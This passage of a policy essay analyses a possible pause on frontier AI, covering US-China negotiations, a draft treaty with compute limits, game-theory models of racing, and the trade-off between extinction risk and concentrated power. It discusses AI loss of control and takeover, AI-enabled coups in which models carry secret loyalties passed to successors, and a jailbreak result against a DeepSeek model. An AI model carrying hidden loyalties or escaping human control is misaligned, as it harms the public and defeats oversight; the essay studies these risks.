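Plan A makes that concession by sharing algorithms and letting China catch up at the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten says an "enforced tie" would favor China because China is losing the race. The AI Futures Project expects a deal to be harder to reach if the United States loses its lead, since China would then have less reason to want one. But a large lead also makes Americans less willing to stop, and Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal.

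Chip sales are the most obvious thing for Washington to restrict, and a shortage in China would also give the United States more time to respond to cheating. But Kokotajlo thinks the existing export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, partly because they lead to smuggling. If Beijing doesn't know where all the chips in China are, it can't prove that it has declared them, even if it wants to. Restricting sales would work better as a threat that the United States withdraws in return for inspections than as a permanent policy.

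Pressure could also confirm Chinese suspicions that a slowdown is another way to hold China back. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist describes meeting Communist Party advisers and AI lab directors in Beijing. When the columnist mentioned nuclear coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark from an unnamed person is weak evidence of government policy, but the suspicion is understandable. Amodei's plan, for example, combines a slowdown with tighter export controls meant to keep China behind.

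The Chinese government may also think it can win without a deal. Kokotajlo said in July that its leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously and believed that time was on their side. He thought they might change their minds if they saw more incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, or realized that the American advantage in chips would keep them behind.

There have been signs of more concern since then. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on AI governance. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's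 *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay shows that the party allows serious discussion of the danger, but wanting to keep AI under control doesn't commit China to slowing down.

### What the two governments have agreed

The two countries had accepted one narrow limit on AI before 2026. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. The agreement restricts how their armed forces use AI, but it does not limit how powerful companies can make it.

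Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponization and runaway AI as the two risks that needed the leaders' attention, according to Townhall. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, later urged the governments to bring up pacing at their September meeting on AI, arguing that a deal would require mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. After a summit that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

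The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of the meeting differ. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

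A commitment to human control is much easier to make than a commitment to pause, because each government can interpret human control for itself and neither has to let the other check. In these accounts, neither country agreed to limit training, declare its chips or admit inspectors. The incident channel comes closest to what a verified pause would need, because governments could use it to ask about a suspicious event before they retaliate. But the channel depends on each government's willingness to report its own failures, and Plan A assumes that both will try to hide them.

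## A global treaty that some states do not join

If the United States and China paused together, other countries could keep going. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that the next-closest developer would catch up with the two leaders in about two years, so they drafted a treaty for the whole world. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and want to halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. They concede that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty.

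### What the draft prohibits

The draft counts the arithmetic operations in each training run and measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
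| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Unrestricted |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only in a declared and monitored data center |

The main limit was already strict when the draft appeared. Training DeepSeek-V3 had taken three times as many operations as it allowed, and training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times as many. Members would have 120 days to find and register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of that size could perform 10^22 operations in a week but would need two years to perform 10^24.

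Members would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers.

Countries that stay out would struggle to buy AI chips or the machines for making them, because members would normally refuse to sell. They could still rent monitored chips inside member countries. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, any member could act against it, normally starting with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters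 and chipmaking equipment.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea acquired them after leaving. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure would be too many with superintelligence, so their draft agreement openly threatens states that do not join.

### Who gains inside the treaty

The United States and China would gain the most control. They would be the first members of the Executive Council, each with a veto, and would receive everything the treaty's technical staff learned about other countries' programs. No other member could import chipmaking equipment unless both agreed.

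The veto would also let either country block an inspection of its own territory if another member suspected a secret data center there, because the Council would have to approve the inspection unanimously. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services, and ultimately on the threat of force, to keep the other in compliance.

The leading AI companies would lose the business of building stronger models. They could keep selling the ones they have, presumably including those they have not yet released, so American companies would keep a lead of some months as long as the treaty worked. Chip companies would lose business too, because the Council could limit how many AI chips they made and the research ban would stop them designing faster ones.

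People could keep using existing open-weight models, since nobody can recall published weights. But Moonshot and Alibaba could no longer train large successors, so the best new open model would have to come from a country outside the treaty.

### What an outsider would need

A state outside the treaty could start by downloading one of the best open models, which would put it only months behind the paused frontier. It could then train the model further, without the limit of 10^23 operations that applies to members, but it would still need a lot of chips to overtake them. The table extends the draft's figures, which assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed.

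| H100s | Cost of chips | Power for chips | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | $500,000 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 7 megawatts | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days |

Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An outsider with 10,000 H100s could therefore complete a final training run of that size in four months. It would need several times as many chips for experiments, unless it relied on published methods.

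Many governments could afford this, and electricity would be a minor problem. Researchers would be harder to find, but the team would not need to be huge. Moonshot's paper on Kimi K2 lists 168 authors. The treaty would also put many people with similar skills out of work. Scher and colleagues suggest paying them to do something else, as an international center did for Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s.

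The main obstacle for a state outside the treaty would be getting chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, so members could cut off most of the supply if Taiwan cooperated. An outsider would then have to rely on the chips it already had or smuggle in more. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it began. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China, so smuggling on the necessary scale is possible. Each additional chip would also help an outsider catch up sooner with a frontier that stands still, as in Gan's model of a follower.

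A state outside the treaty would also have to protect its data centers. Intelligence services can probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s, may or may not find one of 1,000, and would struggle to find one of fewer than 100. A program big enough to reach the frontier quickly would therefore be visible, and would survive only if treaty members were afraid to attack it. The most dangerous outsider would be a nuclear-armed state, or a close ally of one, that already had a large stock of chips.

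If a country outside the treaty succeeded in developing more advanced AI, it could sell better models than any member could legally train, or use them in its armed forces. Even an unfinished program would give it bargaining power, since members might offer a lot to get it to stop.

### How a fixed limit weakens

A limit on operations becomes less effective as developers learn to achieve more with each operation. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which is the main reason the draft bans research as well as large training runs.

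Nobody knows with any confidence how fast the compute needed to reach a given AI capability is falling. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly fall between 2023 and 2025. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI describes a fall of several times a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay the same.

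The next table shows what each rate would mean if the research ban failed completely.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Years until 10^24 operations achieve what 10^26 do today | Years until the limit of 16 chips must fall to one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The lower rates probably describe algorithmic progress under a treaty better, because many past improvements helped mainly in larger and larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for less than a 100-fold improvement at small scale between 2012 and 2023, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. That is under 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. MIRI's high figures also come from years when developers could learn from increasingly strong models, which would stop appearing under a treaty.

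Even so, some progress would be hard to prevent. Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better training data, and a group cleaning up data is much harder to spot than one running a huge data center.

AI systems that do research are a more serious problem. The draft lets people keep using existing models because those of 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic says Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research. Barnett, who also helped write the draft, now argues that once a model can automate AI research, governments must control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones. Controlling use is far harder, because a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, and 16 H100s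 have nearly 1.3 terabytes of memory, so an unmonitored cluster could run such a model. The very largest, like Kimi K3, would need more chips or heavy compression.

*Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. The draft treaty's technical director could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could block the change and let the limit become outdated if it thought delay favored its own program.

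### When staying out is rational

Even a country able to continue might prefer to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when a pause serves a state's own interest. In the paper's model, two states each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, but is less likely to. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states.

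The value of a safe win is 1. The winner's advantage, *W*, determines what is left for the loser, who gets 1 − *W* if the winner's AI is safe. With *W* at 1, the loser gets nothing. The cost of losing control, *C*, uses the same scale and can be greater than 1. A state's expected payoff is

payoff = P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is the chance that its own AI would be safe and *r* is the chance that its rival's would be. Each is 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for one that pauses. Depending on the numbers, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

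- **Safe Harmony:** losing control would be so costly that each state pauses whatever the other does.
- **Trust:** each state prefers to pause if its rival pauses, but to race if its rival races.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears defeat more than it fears losing control.

Suppose two equally capable states compete for everything (*W* = 1), and losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good (*C* = 2). With fairly little uncertainty about the technology, one state's payoffs are:

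| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It pauses** | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| **It races** | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Racing against a rival that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but the added danger outweighs the benefit. A state therefore pauses if it trusts its rival to pause, and races otherwise. This is the Trust world, where inspections would help a great deal. If *C* were only 1, racing against a pausing rival would yield 0.57, and both would race. By the same formula, equal rivals are in the Trust world when *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that.

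A country outside the treaty would usually be far behind. Suppose the members, acting as one player, have a 95% chance of winning if both sides pause or both race. With *W* at 1 and *C* at 2, the outsider gets 0.05 by pausing while the members pause and 0.10 by racing, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5% to 19%. If the outsider races, the members get 0.75 by continuing to pause and only 0.51 by racing too. The members therefore pause and the outsider races, as in the Subversion world, because the outsider has so little to lose that it accepts a danger the members would not.

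The outsider would stop racing if it thought losing control was at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win was good. Members could also let the loser of the race keep half the benefits, in which case the outsider would do slightly better by pausing (0.53 against 0.51). Or they could threaten it with a penalty. An expected penalty of just 0.06 would cancel its gain from racing. The draft treaty does some of both, offering chips to members and threatening outsiders with force.

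The model leaves out such penalties. It also has only two players, who choose once, and ends as soon as either builds superintelligence. In practice, a government's choice depends on how much harm it believes loss of control would cause. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom belong to the Future of Life Institute, argue that this perceived harm is rising, and cite opinion polls, experts' warnings and new government safety institutes. That evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't establish whether a particular government's *C* is closer to 1 or 10.

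Staying out of the treaty would make little sense for most countries. They have almost no chance of building superintelligence first. A halt would protect them even if they didn't join, which would tempt them to leave the burden to others, but they would then lose easy access to AI chips. Staying out is rational for a government that already has chips and researchers, doubts that superintelligence is dangerous, expects members to keep the benefits of AI to themselves, and thinks nobody would dare attack it. A government might also refuse at first in order to negotiate better terms for joining.

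### When the limits end

Scher and colleagues set no end date for the limits they propose. They would consider lifting them once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that the methods work, and governments can prevent misuse. They also want a single, internationally monitored AI project to exist by then.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews earlier arms and environmental treaties and finds none that specified what had to be achieved for the treaty to end. Most only explained how a member could leave. Finke compares several possible conditions for ending an AI treaty, each of which somebody could game. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare in advance. If the limits end after a period without AI accidents, anyone who wants to keep them could cause an accident. A panel of experts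 might judge the danger more accurately, but governments could disagree with it about which dangers matter. If the treaty ends only when a particular country joins a global project, that country can keep the treaty in force by refusing to join.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members hadn't agreed on those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Members could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about four months, so members could respond if an outsider started building one.

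The short notice period would help members stay ahead of an outsider but make them less safe from each other. Under Finke's terms, the United States or China could apparently leave with its chips and restart four months later, whereas a country leaving under the MIRI draft would first lose its large clusters.

If the limits ended all at once, the companies with the most chips and the strongest saved models would be best placed, and today's American leaders would probably have both. Destroying the saved models would not solve this because, as Barnett points out, no one can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A country that had stayed out of the treaty, or had secretly continued its research, might have better methods than any of these companies.

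Finke would raise the limit gradually, which would help smaller competitors at first. A developer with 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about four months, so companies in many countries could reach a new limit set at that level. At 10^27 operations, finishing in the same time would require 100,000 H100s, and the owners of the largest data centers would pull ahead again. If a global project took over instead, the frontier would belong to whichever governments controlled the project, and private companies would not get it back. Finke warns that such a project could become powerful even compared with a single member state.

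## Counting the outcomes as extinction risk and as concentrated power

A global AI project could keep its AI under control and still leave its managers in charge of everyone else. People who worry mainly about extinction might accept that danger more readily than those who worry mainly about concentrated power. Other pauses raise the same conflict, because they can leave today's leading companies ahead or give a rival state or developers of open-weight models time to catch up.

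### The leading companies stay ahead

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a larger lead gives the leading developer more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is especially valuable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's governance team, warns that a coordinated pause gets harder as more developers become able to do frontier work.

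But a lead reduces the risk of extinction only if the leader uses it to slow down. Three companies far ahead of the rest of the world can still race each other, as in Gan's example. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A company with no rivals has less reason to do either. Dependence on a few suppliers also creates a risk that one failure could spread through many companies at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model use that businesses built into their own software.

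Under the concentration-focused definition, the lead itself is the danger. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and they can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson wrote with two colleagues, describes three ways in which AI better than top human experts could remove that obstacle:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** An army replaces soldiers with robots that follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first when they conflict. The head of state then orders a coup.
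- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive tells the company's AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. Each model passes it to its successor, until loyal models control weapons.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI that is far better at hacking, strategy or weapons design than anything available to those who might stop them.

Forethought considers a single project with a long lead the most dangerous case. If several developers have equally good AI, they can check each other's models for hidden loyalties, and an army can buy from more than one of them. If one developer is far ahead, perhaps only its own staff and AI systems could find a hidden loyalty, and they may have put it there. A pause that kept OpenAI, Anthropic and Google level with each other would therefore be much safer than one that left a single company far ahead.

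The leading companies already have some exclusive access, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both trained models stronger than those they sell, but this falls far short of what a coup would require. In April 2025, Forethought judged that a coup of this kind would need much more advanced AI than existed then. Two of the three routes to a coup it described also require governments or armies to put AI in important positions. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but armies still depend on people.

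*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself, so anyone who predicts one should explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Forethought's answer for a single country is that AI would replace the people who could have refused to cooperate. It is less certain that control of one country would lead to control of the world. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so a group that seized one government might still be far from lasting control over everyone. Global control would be easier to reach if AI improved itself very quickly. In that case, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI would at some point determine what happened to the world, and others would regain power only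 if the project chose to give it back.

A halt to training would postpone these dangers and leave time to write rules for military AI and develop better audits. A limit on public release would increase them, because only insiders could use the best models. In a post about the report *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson argues that the risk of a coup might persuade people to slow AI down even if the risk of an AI takeover does not.

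### One national or allied project

A government that wanted to keep its lead and end the race between its companies might merge their frontier work. In its analysis of a single Western project, Forethought expects less racing within the West, though teams inside the project could still compete and regulation might achieve much of the same result. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling chips could extend the American lead, but China might respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop at the crucial time.

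The effect on power is easier to predict. The project would have no Western competitor to expose its mistakes and no commercial reason to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the government than several companies would be, so the project and the government would be weaker checks on each other. For this reason, Forethought guesses that centralizing would do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

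Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or a single state. His proposal partly overlaps with Forethought's advice for making a central project harder to capture, which includes oversight by legislators, courts and allied countries, and letting several organizations sell access to the models.

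They disagree mainly about whether such safeguards would last. Competing companies sell access because they would otherwise lose customers, while a central project would do so only because a policy required it, and a sufficiently powerful project could ignore the policy. This is a strong objection to a purely national project. An allied project could partly address the objection by putting some of the chips in other member countries, so that those countries would not have to rely on a promise alone.

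MIRI's governance team rated a national project against three other paths:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internationally coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

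By these ratings, the two definitions hardly conflict. The halt is the best path for avoiding loss of control and at least ties for best on lock-in, while the national project does badly on both. But the ratings are the judgments of a team that favors a halt. The halt's medium rating for lock-in also depends on who would enforce it. MIRI's later draft treaty, for instance, would give the United States and China a veto over its council's decisions.

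### A rival state catches up

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues against letting China catch up and describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and democracies lead by 12 to 24 months. In the other, China has caught up or nearly caught up, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

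Anthropic also doubts that Chinese developers take enough care. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When testers at CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are better evidence about misuse than about loss of control, since a model that refuses to help criminals might still pursue goals of its own. But they suggest that Chinese developers put less effort into safety, which Gan assumed in finding that a second program adds to the risk.

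A smaller American lead could also reduce the risk by making a joint pause easier to negotiate. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it in second place. Anthropic believes instead that safety talks go best when the United States is far ahead. Both could be right about different agreements. A large American lead might persuade China to discuss testing standards, which would require few concessions, but make it less willing to accept a pause that preserved the lead.

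If the danger being counted is concentrated power, a Chinese lead would be especially dangerous because the Communist Party already faces few checks at home. Anthropic argues that AI could free such a government from its dependence on human enforcers, and points to the surveillance of Xinjiang, where the authorities use facial recognition and collect biometric data. The mechanism is the same as in the coups Forethought describes, except that here the rulers would already be in power.

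Two equal powers could still prevent a worse outcome, in which one group rules the world. Forethought warns that a group that seized power in the country leading in AI might go on to dominate all the others. A rival with equally good AI would make that much harder. 80,000 Hours adds that a single world government would have no foreign enemy to bring it down, so it could last far longer than past dictatorships did.

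Parity between the United States and China could reduce the chance of a single world ruler while raising the risk of dictatorship within either country. Armies that fear a close rival may automate before they have made their systems safe against a coup, and leaders can use the foreign threat to demand personal control.

### Capability spreads through open models

Open-weight models would give more groups a starting point for work that a pause prohibits. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay about the dangers of a single dominant project, concedes that decentralized development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. Misuse would also be less likely if only one group had dangerous AI. However, a biological attack counts under the extinction-focused definition only if it could kill everyone or cause a permanent loss of control to AI.

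The effect of open models spreading during a pause depends on when the pause begins. If governments paused frontier development while the leading models were still safe for everyone to have, open models with the same abilities would add little extinction risk and would end the leaders' exclusive access. If the leading models were already dangerous, their abilities would keep spreading through open models during the pause. Wider access would also help defenders, though probably less against biological attacks than against hacking.

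As AI spreads, people could also lose control without anyone taking over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, much less of the economy would depend on what ordinary people want. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies, much as some states rely on oil revenue and are less responsive to their citizens.

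Competition would drive this process. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that let AI make faster decisions, and a country that relied on human officials and soldiers would fear falling behind its rivals. Having many competitors would not protect people and might speed up their replacement. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose access to the land and energy they need to live, so the process might end in extinction without any AI system planning it.

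*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A pause would interrupt that progress, but companies could keep replacing workers with existing models, and might do so faster if the halt moved all chips to serving customers. A pause would also give governments time to decide how people should earn a living and keep their political influence before AI could do even more of their work.

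Open models have a clear benefit for anyone worried about a small group taking over. Forethought thinks even AI with abilities useful for a coup would be less dangerous if everyone had it, because groups could keep each other in check. But *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that once rivals and open models match Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, a smaller group could disrupt important computer systems at a decisive moment. Both arguments could be right if open models make it easier to start a coup but harder to keep power afterward.

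Open weights also don't distribute the hardware needed to run them. A company with 1,000 times as many chips as its opponents can run 1,000 times as many copies of the same model. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* adds that automation would move income from workers to owners even if many developers had equally good models. Open models would do much more to weaken the companies that sell AI than those that own data centers.

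### Different fears of concentrated power

People who fear concentrated power disagree about who is most likely to abuse it. Those who fear a company will dislike a pause that preserves its lead, but may welcome one in which officials inspect its models. Those who fear their own government may think the inspections are worse than the company. 80,000 Hours accepts that government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. The June order against Anthropic showed how quickly Washington can restrain a leading company, and whether people find that reassuring or alarming will depend on whom they fear more.

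Dario Amodei fears both foreign autocracies and democratic governments that misuse AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes an essay in which he rules out AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda by democracies against their own people. He also worries about drone armies with too few "fingers on the button", meaning a handful of people could use them without anyone else's cooperation. But he considers some of the same tools legitimate when democracies use them against autocracies. That distinction holds only while the country remains a democracy, because a leader who seized power would inherit whatever its intelligence services had built.

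People who mainly fear a foreign autocracy have the most reason to oppose a pause by their own country alone. They might still support one if it came with export controls and ended before the rival caught up. Who counts as foreign depends on where someone lives. A commenter on Davidson's post points out that one government's control of the most powerful AI would exclude everyone outside that country, even without a coup. A Brazilian or Indian citizen might therefore fear American and Chinese control about equally, and prefer open models to either.

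### An invented comparison

Made-up numbers can show how these fears change which outcome looks better. Suppose outcome A, in which the leading companies stay ahead, has a 10% risk of extinction or loss of control. If humanity avoids that, there is a 20% risk of lasting control by a few people. In outcome B, capability spreads, and the corresponding risks are 15% and 8%.

Let *w* be how bad concentrated power is compared with extinction. A value of 0 means it doesn't matter, and 1 means the two are equally bad. The expected losses are

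A: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 × *w* = 0.10 + 0.18*w*

B: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.08 × *w* = 0.15 + 0.068*w*

A and B have equal losses when *w* is about 0.45. A is better below that value because its extinction risk is lower, and B is better above it because power is less likely to become concentrated.

People can reasonably choose very different values of *w*. 80,000 Hours gives some reasons for a low one. AI might make everyone rich, a ruler whose position was completely secure would have less reason to repress people, and the people in power might want to improve the world. 80,000 Hours doesn't find these reasons very persuasive, because people willing to seize power may well be cruel, strikes would achieve nothing once AI did the work, and AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. Davidson thinks one person ruling the world might be even worse than an AI takeover,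 which would put *w* above 1.

The answer also changes if someone fears only one kind of ruler. The next table divides the invented risks of 20% and 8% among three possible rulers, from the point of view of someone living in the leading country. The last column gives the value of *w* above which B is better for someone who cares only about extinction and that ruler.

| Who gains lasting control | Risk in A | Risk in B | B is better when *w* is above |
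| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company | 10% | 1% | 0.61 |
| The person's own government | 8% | 2% | 0.91 |
| A foreign autocracy | 2% | 5% | Never |

Someone who fears only a foreign autocracy always prefers A, because it carries less of both dangers. Someone who considers control by a company as bad as extinction prefers B. The two could assign *w* the same value, agree on every probability and still disagree about the pause.

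### Where the two definitions agree

A race can make both catastrophes more likely because developers in a hurry have less time to check whether a model has goals of its own or whether somebody has given it a secret loyalty. Forethought's analysis of a single project concludes that racing increases the risks of AI takeover, dangerous spread and coups, because protecting against each takes time and money. A pause that slowed a race and funded those protections could be an improvement under both definitions, even if it also helped incumbents keep their lead.

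Davidson compares an AI that seizes power for itself with an AI that seizes power for a small group, and finds that the two threats work in nearly the same way. Many of the same protections would help against both, including audits for hidden goals, security against tampering, monitoring of what AI systems do and openness about their abilities. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could help with both threats if their access extends to how the companies train and use their internal models.

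Dangerous abilities can be kept from the public without leaving them with one person. In its coup report, Forethought recommends giving different groups access to different abilities. Several government bodies would oversee military AI, while people protecting critical systems would get hacking tools before anyone else. Employees and auditors would have access to AI that does AI research, and most people could use AI for planning and strategy. Anthropic's Project Glasswing roughly follows this advice for hacking. A pause could use similar arrangements to limit misuse without giving a chief executive or president exclusive access.

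The definitions give different answers if rule by a small group would prevent an AI takeover. One commenter on Davidson's post argues that if such rule were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and always prevented one, it would be worth risking whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. Another replies that someone attempting a coup would have to trust AI with enormous power, which would also give a misaligned AI an excellent chance to take over. A human coup would therefore succeed mainly when the AI was well aligned and an AI takeover was already less likely. The reply seems right about a coup that relies on AI, but it applies less to a ruler who already has power and uses it to stop AI development.

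### Disagreements about facts

Many apparent disagreements about values are really about probabilities. In the invented example, lowering B's extinction risk from 15% to 12% lowers the *w* at which the outcomes are equal from 0.45 to 0.18. If A's risk of concentrated power were 12% instead of 20%, B would be better only if concentrated power were more than 1.25 times as bad as extinction. Forecasters' estimates easily differ by as much as these changes in risk.

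The largest factual disagreement is over how likely people are to lose control of AI. MIRI's governance team expects this by default if developers build superintelligence soon. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most parts of the scenario only weakly plausible, but concludes that the uncertainty is serious enough to justify further study.

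The more a pause lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, the more added risk of concentrated power it could justify. Suppose someone considers lasting control by a few as bad as extinction and thinks that, without a pause, it has a 20% chance of happening if humanity survives. In Gan's model, a 12-month American halt with safety research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80% to 29%. This person should favor the halt unless it would raise the chance of concentrated power, if humanity survives, above 77%. If a pause instead lowered the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 2%, raising the chance of concentrated power from 20% to just over 22% would cancel the benefit.

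People also disagree about how quickly a small lead could grow. The model behind *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* depends most on how much a company's lead speeds up its research. If the effect is weak, incumbents that keep their lead are ordinary large companies that laws and competitors can restrain. If it is strong, a lead of a few months could become permanent soon after a pause ends, especially if the restart brings the sudden jump that Belrose feared. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up fits either possibility, because Anthropic's rivals also have AI assistants.
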